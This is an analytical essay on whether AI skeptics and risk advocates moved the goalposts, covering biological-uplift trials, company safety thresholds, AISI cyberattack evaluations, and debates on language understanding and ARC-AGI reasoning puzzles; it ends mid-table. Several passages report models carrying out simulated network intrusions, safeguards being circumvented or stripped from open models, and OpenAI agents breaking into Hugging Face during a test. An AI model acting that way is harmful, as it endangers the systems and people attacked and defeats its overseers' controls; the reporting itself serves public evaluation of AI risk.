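The first two large tests came out in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the research organization RAND in which teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Because an attacker needs both, RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which gives a plan scoring 9 and 1 a 3 rather than a 5.

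RAND found that plans written with AI were not significantly more viable than those written without it. But it had only 15 teams, four of them working without AI, and thought that differences in members' skills probably mattered much more than access to a model. It also said it had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested individuals, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, and reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Experts who had a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts with only the internet. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study involved no laboratory work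 and, with 100 participants, could detect only very large effects.

Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive. They were still good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2023 had already made biological attacks easy, but poor evidence against Amodei, who had told the senators that the models of the time were unreliable and whose forecast was for 2025 and 2026.

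### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which include filters meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed these protections. It said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold for requiring them. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, but he said the company could not rule the risk out.

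OpenAI followed a similar path. In June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company expected its coming models to reach "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. A month later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on the web, as High, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the product met the definition. According to Fortune (2025), one defender of the decision said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without comprehensive safeguards. In August OpenAI gave the same explanation for treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

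OpenAI had said in June that o3 was below High. Yet AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, by a critic who follows the companies' safety tests, found that ChatGPT agent performed similarly to models like o3 on OpenAI's evaluations. The new classification therefore reflects how much doubt OpenAI was willing to accept more than a sudden jump in ability.

Both companies made these decisions at the start of Amodei's window and said they were acting before they knew whether a model had crossed the threshold. The decisions therefore don't confirm his warning, and critics would be wrong to call them false alarms later.

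### 153 novices in a laboratory

The strongest public measurement comes from a randomized trial that ran from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half could use the internet without AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

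Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks modeled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work, and they had to find out for themselves which materials to use. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

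On that measure, completion of the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no sign of uplift, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

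The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling, although the model gave a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after learning that there were too few successes for the planned one.

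Hong and colleagues were fair in adopting a new measure after a disappointing result, though such a change invites the accusation of moving the goalposts. They led with the result they had registered, labeled the second analysis as post-hoc and concluded only that there was a modest benefit. The accusation would be justified against someone who quotes the 1.42 without the interval or the failed main measure.

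People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and other materials to use, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

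The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported a larger figure. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. This odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the two groups' success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the AI group, or 2.7 times as high.

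Writing instructions is also easier than following them. AISI says novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In a randomized trial, Hong and colleagues looked for a link between model use and success in the cell-growing task and did not find one. Their trial deserves more weight because AISI did not publish the numbers behind its claim.

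The trial counts against the early end of Amodei's estimate. Two years after his testimony, with the filters off, AI had not supplied what most novices were missing. The result is much weaker evidence about July 2026, since it predates that year's models. The trial also left out people with some training, whom AI might help more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case.

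### Known weapons and novel weapons

In 2026 Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, described two levels of chemical and biological ability. CB-1 concerns existing weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones, for which a model would have to stand in for rare expert talent. In June Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic also treated its new model, Claude Opus 5, as CB-1 but not CB-2.

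The wording was firmer in September, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 abilities and so could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This was a claim that the model had crossed a threshold, whereas treating a model as if it had an ability is a precaution. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

Amodei's forecast is about CB-1, because he was worried about expertise that already existed but was hard to get. OpenAI's safety head, Johannes Heidecke, made the same distinction in June 2025, when Futurism quoted him as more worried about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" than about new threats. Therefore, a skeptic can't dismiss the 2023 warning by pointing out that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2.

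The September judgment still falls short of what Amodei described. "Meaningfully help" is an easier standard to meet than filling in all the missing pieces, so calling his forecast confirmed on that basis would move the goalposts. Amodei also runs the company that made the judgment. A review by MCNAIR points out that Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 depends on evaluations requiring a lot of human work, and that the newest automated test for this level dates from May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic has also moved the CB-2 threshold, in a rewording it called a clarification.

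Amodei does reasonably well on the five questions. He stated an ability and a date in advance, and neither he nor Anthropic seems to have replaced them afterwards. But the period he named has ended, and the best public evidence on whether he was right is one trial of older models and the company's own judgment. A second trial with 2026 models would help more than further argument about what he meant, particularly if people on both sides said beforehand what success rate would change their minds.

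### Simulated break-ins

Amodei wrote much less about cyberattacks. He listed cybersecurity among the areas in which people could misuse AI on a grand scale, but he reported no study of it and wrote only that misuse like that in biology "may be possible". The measured change has since been much larger in cybersecurity than in biology. A model can carry out a test attack by itself, so its success does not depend on a novice's manual skill.

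AISI grades its cyber tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By 2025 they completed half of them on average, and a model had for the first time completed an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

However, AISI wrote in the same report that models "still struggle to complete realistic, step-by-step cyber challenges". In a simulated network with nine stages, they were getting better at the easiest of the first three but seldom completed the other two. The claim that AI could solve puzzles but not carry out a whole attack matched the evidence at the time.

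That doubt lasted only a few months. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, Computing reported in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten.

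AISI also had to correct its own estimate of the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, were doubling every eight months, or about 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI published both estimates and said it did not know whether the two models marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

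AISI stated the limits of its measurements when it published the results. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the attacker began with access to them. Only six tasks in the set used for the trend would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set could not measure how much further its ability went. AISI is now building harder simulations with active defenses. It would be unfair to accuse AISI, or a skeptic who asks for the same thing, of moving the goalposts, because real attackers usually face defended networks and AISI had already acknowledged the gap.

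OpenAI's own ratings rose over the same period. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and Critical if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it placed Astra at that level.

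In less than seven months, OpenAI went from taking a precaution to saying that the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and a reputation for dangerous ability can be good advertising. But AISI, which does not sell models, found rapid progress in models from two companies, so the evidence that capabilities are rising does not depend on OpenAI's word.

### From "no uplift" to "no attacks"

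Some skeptics have reportedly gone from saying that AI gives no uplift to saying that it gives uplift but nobody has used it in a real attack. RAND and OpenAI, which published early "no uplift" findings, did not change their tests to protect their conclusions. RAND said in 2024 that models were changing quickly and that someone should keep watching them. OpenAI called its result a starting point, and openly changed its position when it expected better models.

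An individual could still move the goalposts. Suppose a commentator argued in 2024 that rules on AI and biology were unnecessary because chatbots offered nothing beyond Google, and now says they are unnecessary because there have been no attacks. She has changed her criterion but kept her conclusion. Her new reason may still be a good one. OpenAI pointed out in January 2024 that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, since someone also has to make it. She has been consistent if she said that at the time. But if she treated uplift as the whole question, she should admit that her first reason has weakened and explain why she still holds her conclusion.

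How much she has to admit depends on the field. In biology, the only large randomized laboratory trial found no significant uplift, so she can still defend much of her old position. In cybersecurity, models now complete simulated attacks unaided, which makes "no uplift" very hard to defend. She also can't claim without qualification that no real attacks have happened, because in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

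AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although an expert needed more than seven hours to break one newer system, compared with ten minutes for an earlier one. It also estimated that openly released models, whose safeguards users can cheaply remove, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, anyone could have had an unguarded model roughly as good as those in the trial by about the spring of 2026. Nobody has publicly traced a large-scale biological attack to such a model. A few months without an attack are weak evidence, since such attacks are rare and take time to prepare, but several years without one would be a good reason to think that some other obstacle, such as materials, skill or motive, matters more than information.

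Risk advocates can make the opposite switch. Someone who predicted in 2023 that terrorists would have used AI in a biological attack by now, and who cites the companies' safeguards as proof, is treating a precaution as if it were the predicted attack. OpenAI gave a better argument for acting early when it wrote in 2025 that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding what safeguards were enough. If skeptics accept only an actual attack as evidence, no one can show them that the safeguards are necessary until the safeguards have failed.

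## Understanding: what language models were said to be unable to do

People who say that language models do not understand language usually mean one of two things. They may mean that a model will fail at particular tasks, such as working out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one. Anyone can check this by asking the model. Or they may mean that a program which has only processed text cannot understand it, however well it answers. No test score can refute this second claim, because it is meant to apply even to a model with a perfect score.

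Both claims are defensible, and a person can hold them together. The problem arises when a skeptic predicts that a model will fail at a task, turns out to be wrong, and then falls back on the principle without acknowledging the mistake.

### Frogs, trophies and grape juice

Gary Marcus published the best-known list of failures in January 2020, in an essay called *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He gave GPT-2 the beginnings of simple stories to finish. When six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. For two trophies plus another, it gave five. When someone had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, GPT-2 placed them at his mother's house. Marcus called such results "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

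The examples showed only what GPT-2 could not do, but the call for different approaches implied that more text and more parameters would not fix these failures. By 2022, GPT-3 was getting most of the items right, and OpenAI had built it in much the same way as GPT-2 but on a far larger scale.

In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis published in MIT Technology Review a new list of GPT-3's failures. In one story, a thirsty person with a cold drank cranberry juice containing a teaspoon of grape juice, and GPT-3 added that the person was now dead. In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained suit trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis wrote that more data makes for more fluent language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". Davis also put the full set of more than 150 prompts online, with about as many successes as failures, so readers could see what the article had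 left out. In 2023, GPT-4 answered most of the published failures correctly.

These later successes are weaker evidence than they look, because the sentences had been on the web for years and may have been in the training text. A fair retest needs new stories of the same kind. But a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out in 2020 that a model may fail a question in one wording and answer it in another.

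The same thing happened in February 2025, when Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of the American states with their population, area and income. He found mistakes and called the excitement about AGI an example of the madness of crowds. He had used the free version, which ran a non-reasoning model from May 2024. When a critic put the same questions to o1, the mistakes did not appear. It was reasonable for Marcus to report the free version's mistakes, since most people used it, but they were poor evidence about how close the industry was to AGI because better models were already on sale.

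Marcus never said in 2020 that he would change his mind if a model counted frogs correctly, so he had no criterion to move. But he had offered the failures as evidence that the method was wrong. When larger models built by the same method stopped failing in those ways, he should have become less confident, yet he drew much the same conclusion from his new lists of failures.

### Sentences or classes of failure

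Marcus's defenders reply that he was naming classes of failure, and that the frogs and the grape juice were only illustrations. The dates support them, because he and Davis had named the classes before GPT-4 answered the examples. Their August 2020 article sorted the examples under headings such as biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs.

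To test whether models have a lasting weakness in a category such as physical common sense, someone has to write new questions in that category for each new model and see whether the error rate falls. On everyday questions like those Marcus and Davis asked, it has fallen a long way. If the weakness were permanent, someone should have been able to build a benchmark of simple questions that stayed hard from one generation of models to the next. The tests that lasted longest have mostly been puzzles and long tasks, which are different from the 2020 categories.

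The complaint that language models are unreliable has held up better. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025, models that could discuss virology at length often gave novices instructions to use the wrong DNA. But unreliability is a matter of degree, and a skeptic who doesn't say what error rate would be low enough can always find another mistake. Marcus has given a rough standard, reliability comparable to a person's or better, and has made more exact bets with dates. Using the complaint against a particular system requires measuring how often people make mistakes at the same job.

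Marcus can also say that the industry eventually invested in different approaches. He had long wanted to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI, and in 2025 he argued that models which write and run code had vindicated him. He has a point, because running a program is a very reliable way to do arithmetic. But this doesn't support his argument about the frogs, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 overcame most of those failures before reasoning models existed.

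### An object on a table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves with it. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said.

LeCun's criterion is unusually good because he named an ability, said that no amount of scaling would produce it, and explained why. OpenAI's chatbots proved him wrong within about a year by answering the question correctly, including versions with other objects. His explanation also failed, because a model does not need to find the sentence he had in mind if it can generalize from thousands of descriptions of trays, carts and moving trains.

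LeCun's wider view was that language carries only a small part of what people know about the world. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning made this case in an essay in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so he did not invent it to explain away the table example. By 2024 he was arguing from the quantity of data, estimating that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. This may turn out to be a good argument about what language models still lack, but he is no longer arguing that a particular fact is out of their reach. People who repeat the wider view should admit that its clearest test went against it.

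### What Pinker wrote

According to Scott Alexander, Steven Pinker began doubting language models in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The fullest statement of his doubts appeared in June 2022 in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, where the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published an essay by Pinker and replied to it. Pinker began by asking whether critics who keep exposing new blunders in new models are "just moving the goalposts".

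Pinker answered by separating two questions. The scientific question is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does. He thought not, for reasons that did not depend on GPT-3's mistakes. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language in three years. Children also need people and surroundings to learn from, and baby talk is nothing like the output of a half-trained GPT. For such questions, he wrote, "it doesn't make sense in science to set up a single benchmark", because scientists need more sensitive tests as they learn more.

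This is a good answer to the scientific question, and later models have done little to weaken it, since they needed even more text. It does not help with the engineering question of whether larger models of the same kind will get better. Pinker's forecast on whether each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last was "Perhaps, though I doubt it." He added that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching AGI, because he considered general intelligence a meaningless concept.

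Pinker's doubt proved wrong in under a year, but he had said beforehand what success would not show, so he did not invent that objection after the fact. He also admitted in the essay that the models had already proved his intuitions wrong about what a large network could do. He wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief except as a stunt, and he took this as a sign that a program that extrapolates text lacks the main purpose of human language, expressing intentions. People now use GPT-3's successors to answer email and write legal briefs.

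Pinker's next test came in an interview with the Harvard Gazette, which Steven Pinker's website (2023) dates to 14 February 2023. Pinker said he had opened his introductory psychology course for 25 years by showing that AI lacked common sense. He had feared that ChatGPT would make the lecture obsolete, but it did not. He asked whether a woman who was alive at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon had been alive at noon, and ChatGPT replied that it lacked the information. Pinker attributed this to the absence of any text in its training that made the point explicit. LeCun gave the same explanation for the table example, and Pinker's failed in the same way, since later models answer the question easily.

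In *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI*, a discussion of his remarks from that month, one reader wondered how people like him would "pivot" once humanlike agents existed. By September 2026, agents had broken into other companies' computers, and Pinker had changed his list of what he considered the real dangers of AI. In 2022 he had listed unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception. His newer list included bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents, but he still rejected the extinction scenarios.

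### A challenge, two letters and a long reply

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts about AI risk, challenged him on X to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and thought that bets should be on verifiable predictions, not an audience's vote. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios were preposterous. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays The Decoder's account, he also admitted underestimating how capable language models would become. Pinker wanted careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, liability and human control.

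Before Alexander listed Pinker's forecasts in his reply, Pinker had already acknowledged that some of them were wrong. This somewhat weakens the list, though Pinker did not say which forecasts went wrong or why.

Alexander's letter began by answering Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity. He wrote that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that nobody needs a philosophical theory to see it. He cited a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine can be larger than a human because some people are tall and thin and others short and fat. It may be unclear which of two such people is bigger, but a cruise ship is bigger than either.

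Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Alexander also cited studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he relied on the single-factor finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score.

### What one number can show

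The index is based, roughly, on a formula in which a model with capability *C* has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark with difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The model should score 50% if *C* equals *D*, and 88% if *a* is 1 and *C* is two units higher than *D*. Epoch AI looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit models' actual scores, and then rescales *C*.

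If one number per model fits dozens of benchmarks well, the abilities those benchmarks measure are rising together, and the number can predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. This counts heavily against Pinker's forecasts. Someone who believes there are as many intelligences as there are goals might expect each new model to improve in some areas and not in others, and on the whole that hasn't happened.

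It is much weaker evidence against his theory. In 2022 Pinker had accepted *g* as a real statistical variable but said it explains nothing about how a mind works, just as horsepower "doesn't explain how cars move". A common factor can also come from the choice of what to compare. If you measure the height and vocabulary of children aged three to eighteen, one factor, age, will account for most of the differences, although height and vocabulary have little to do with each other. Pooling weak models with strong ones has a similar effect, because developers increased computation, data and engineering effort together.

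Another limit of the index is that it covers only abilities for which somebody has written a benchmark, so it could keep rising while models made no progress on an ability that nobody tests. It cannot show where human ability falls on its scale unless people take the same tests, and it does not show how long the rise will last. Alexander claims in his letter that models will eventually pass humans even at the things models do worst. The index is compatible with this claim, but he has to assume that every ability that matters will keep improving.

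In 2022, Aaronson tried to avoid defining intelligence. He suggested imagining an AI that thinks as Einstein did but a thousand times faster, along with others like it. If these machines left human thinkers with little to do, he argued, most people would call them superintelligent. Pinker objected that Einstein was wrong about quantum physics and naive about world government, and that faster thinking would not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. Both objections are reasonable, but the second is about the pace of science, and a machine could still out-think people while waiting for experimental results.

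Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, replied to Alexander at length on 23 November. He opened with the mass killing in *AI 2027* and Alexander's estimate that the chance of human extinction was between one in five and one in three, so by then the argument was at least as much about doom as about what models can do. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, gave Pinker a point for treating intelligence as a mechanism and asked of Alexander's smarter-than-human machine, "Smarter at what?" Robbins also noted that both men thought AI was dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

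Pinker suggested a bet on verifiable predictions, which would suit the dispute about intelligence. The two of them could choose several tasks that models now do badly and write down whether they expect models to improve at each as the index rises.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguist Emily Bender's argument that language models lack understanding does not depend on their failing at any task. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, published *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper defines *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and *meaning* as a relation between a form and something outside language. When a person speaks, that something is an intent, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Bender and Koller argue that a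 model trained only on text cannot learn how expressions relate to intents, because its training data contains only the expressions.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

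This works for small talk. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can send back congratulations because B has responded to such news that way before. A takes the reply as a sign of understanding, but A is supplying the meaning. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, put the idea to practical use. It begins with the energy and money that ever larger models require, then argues that an enormous collection of web text over-represents the people who write most online, and that nobody can properly document or check so much text. It also argues that a language model strings together forms according to how they combined in its training text, with no intent behind them, and that readers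 see coherence because they are used to looking for a mind behind words. It warns that this can cause harm, since people may trust or spread convincing text for which no one is responsible. The argument assumes that the models will be fluent, so their later fluency does not count against it.

The argument has drawn several objections. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text does record. People understand many words for things they have never encountered, and some for things that do not exist. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested that a model's words may refer to things the way ordinary people's words do. A person who can't recognize an elm can still talk about elms because others in their community can recognize one, and perhaps a model trained on that community's writing can refer to elms in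 the same way.

Other objectors used experiments or mathematics. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They found a record of the board's state inside the model, and when they altered the record, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had therefore learned something about the board from form alone. This is an easy case, because a list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, while an ordinary sentence determines very little about the world. William Merrill and colleagues got a mixed result in a mathematical study. A learner that can find out which expressions are equal can recover meanings in artificial languages where each expression always has the same value, but not in some languages where the value depends on context.

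Bender has kept the reasons and conclusion she set out in 2020, before the models became impressive, so the redefinition charge doesn't apply to her. In May 2023, after GPT-4, she published another thought experiment, in which you sit in the National Library of Thailand with every book you could want, except those that contain pictures or any language you already know. She argued that you would never learn what the Thai means without something beyond the script itself. In 2025 she and Alex Hanna were still dismissing talk of AGI.

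Her position has stayed consistent partly because evidence cannot count against it. If understanding requires intents that text does not contain, a text-only model is excluded whatever it does. Such a definition is legitimate in philosophy, as it was for John Searle on chess, but it limits the conclusions the argument can support. The argument is no reason to expect a model to fail to find a flaw in a company's software, and a legislator who takes "it does not understand" to mean "it cannot do much" has misunderstood it.

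Bender and Koller did invite that reading with the bear, because that part of their argument was a prediction about tasks, and the prediction failed. In an appendix to their paper, they gave GPT-2 the plea for help, and its replies were useless. Later chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender can say that the training text is full of survival advice, but the octopus had also listened for a long time, and the story works only if the octopus fails when something new comes up.

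Bender and Koller's claim in principle also covers only systems that learn from form alone, and they allowed that other data could teach some meaning. GPT-4 took in images as well as text, and developers now train models on the results of running code. Whether a picture of a bear or an error message supplies the missing connection between words and meaning is debatable, and the 2020 argument does not settle it.

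### Hofstadter's collapse of confidence

In June 2022, the month of Pinker's essay, Douglas Hofstadter described some of GPT-3's failures in the Economist. He and a colleague had asked it nonsensical questions, such as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it gave an exact time. He called it "cluelessly clueless" because it did not notice that the questions were absurd. Yet Aaronson, who was exchanging emails with him and the other skeptics that month, reported that Hofstadter was more terrified than the others of how powerful such systems would become.

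A year later he reversed his judgment in a video interview. He said he had always thought that machines could in principle rival human intelligence, but had not worried because the prospect seemed so distant. Now he felt some of his "core beliefs" collapsing and thought that AI might soon leave people far behind. He described the experience as traumatic. The performance of systems he had expected to stay shallow had changed his mind.

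In the Atlantic that July, Hofstadter objected to a reader who had asked GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found the result hollow and nothing like him, though he believed the technology behind it might overtake humanity. As with chess in 1996, he said openly that he had been wrong. But in 1996 he had changed his mind about the game and kept his low opinion of machines, whereas this time he came to think more highly of the machines, which frightened him.

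## Reasoning: puzzles, mathematics and reasoning models

Hofstadter changed his mind about machines in general. Whether they can reason is a narrower question, but it is hard to settle because people use "reason" in at least four senses.

A school problem might ask how many whole eggs Ana has if she buys three boxes of twelve and breaks five. A machine that answers 31, and gets many other unfamiliar sums right, reasons in the sense of giving right answers to new problems. Some critics also want a valid procedure, meaning steps that follow from one another and would work for any number of boxes. Robustness to rewording means still getting the answer right when Ana's name is changed to Ben, or when the question mentions that two of the eggs were brown. A human-like process resembles what goes on in a person's head. A pocket calculator follows a valid procedure that isn't human-like, and a pupil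 who copies from a neighbor can give right answers without following any procedure.

Critics have mostly used "reasoning" in one sense each. François Chollet has asked since 2019 whether AI can solve new problems. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, wants valid plans that someone can check. In 2024, researchers at Apple tested whether models could handle reworded problems, and in 2025 whether they could carry out long procedures. Melanie Mitchell's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) concerns process, and discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans. Experiments on how people and machines solve the same problem could refute her, but test scores could not. Critics who switch senses after a result goes against them, without saying so, are moving the goalposts.

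### Colored grids

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He thought great skill at one task proved little, because a developer can give a system that skill through enough practice or data. He published the definition with a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only the knowledge a small child has about objects, counting and symmetry.

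On the ARC puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although crude programs that tried combinations of simple operations could reach about 50%. Chollet concluded that language models store millions of small procedures and fetch the one that fits the prompt, but cannot build a new one when none fits. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his complaint from that period that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into language models.

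On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported a very different result for an early version of o3. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the scores as 75.7% on unpublished puzzles within a $10,000 budget, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. In his view, AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI.

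Judging by the record, Chollet mostly did not move the goalposts. He had said repeatedly that year that passing ARC would not amount to AGI, and his foundation had been working on a successor, ARC-AGI-2, since 2022. He also made a testable prediction, based on early data, that o3 might score under 30% on the new puzzles even with enormous computation, while a smart person would score over 95%.

OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1, at two settings, and no higher than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet was therefore right that the new puzzles would be hard for o3, but less right that they would be "easy for regular humans". Ordinary test-takers averaged about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, though at least two people had solved each puzzle.

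After o3's result, ARC Prize also began to require that every score be reported with its cost. o3's better score had cost about $4,560 a puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. Adding a condition just after a machine has done well is suspicious, but Chollet had defined intelligence as efficiency five years earlier and the budget limit was already in place. The cost is also useful to know, because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems of similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

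### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the grids with small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring compares the AI with the second-best of ten first-time human players. The score is the number of actions that player needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared. An AI that takes 100 actions where the player took 10 scores 1%. Someone who needed one and a half times as many actions as that player would score 44%, so a typical person would not score 100%, even though people can solve every game.

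The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines beating the test as matching or exceeding human efficiency on games the system has never seen, averaged over all the private games. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet also said in advance that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

| Version | Launched | Leading models at first | Later scores |
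| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% and 87.5% (early o3, December 2024); 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
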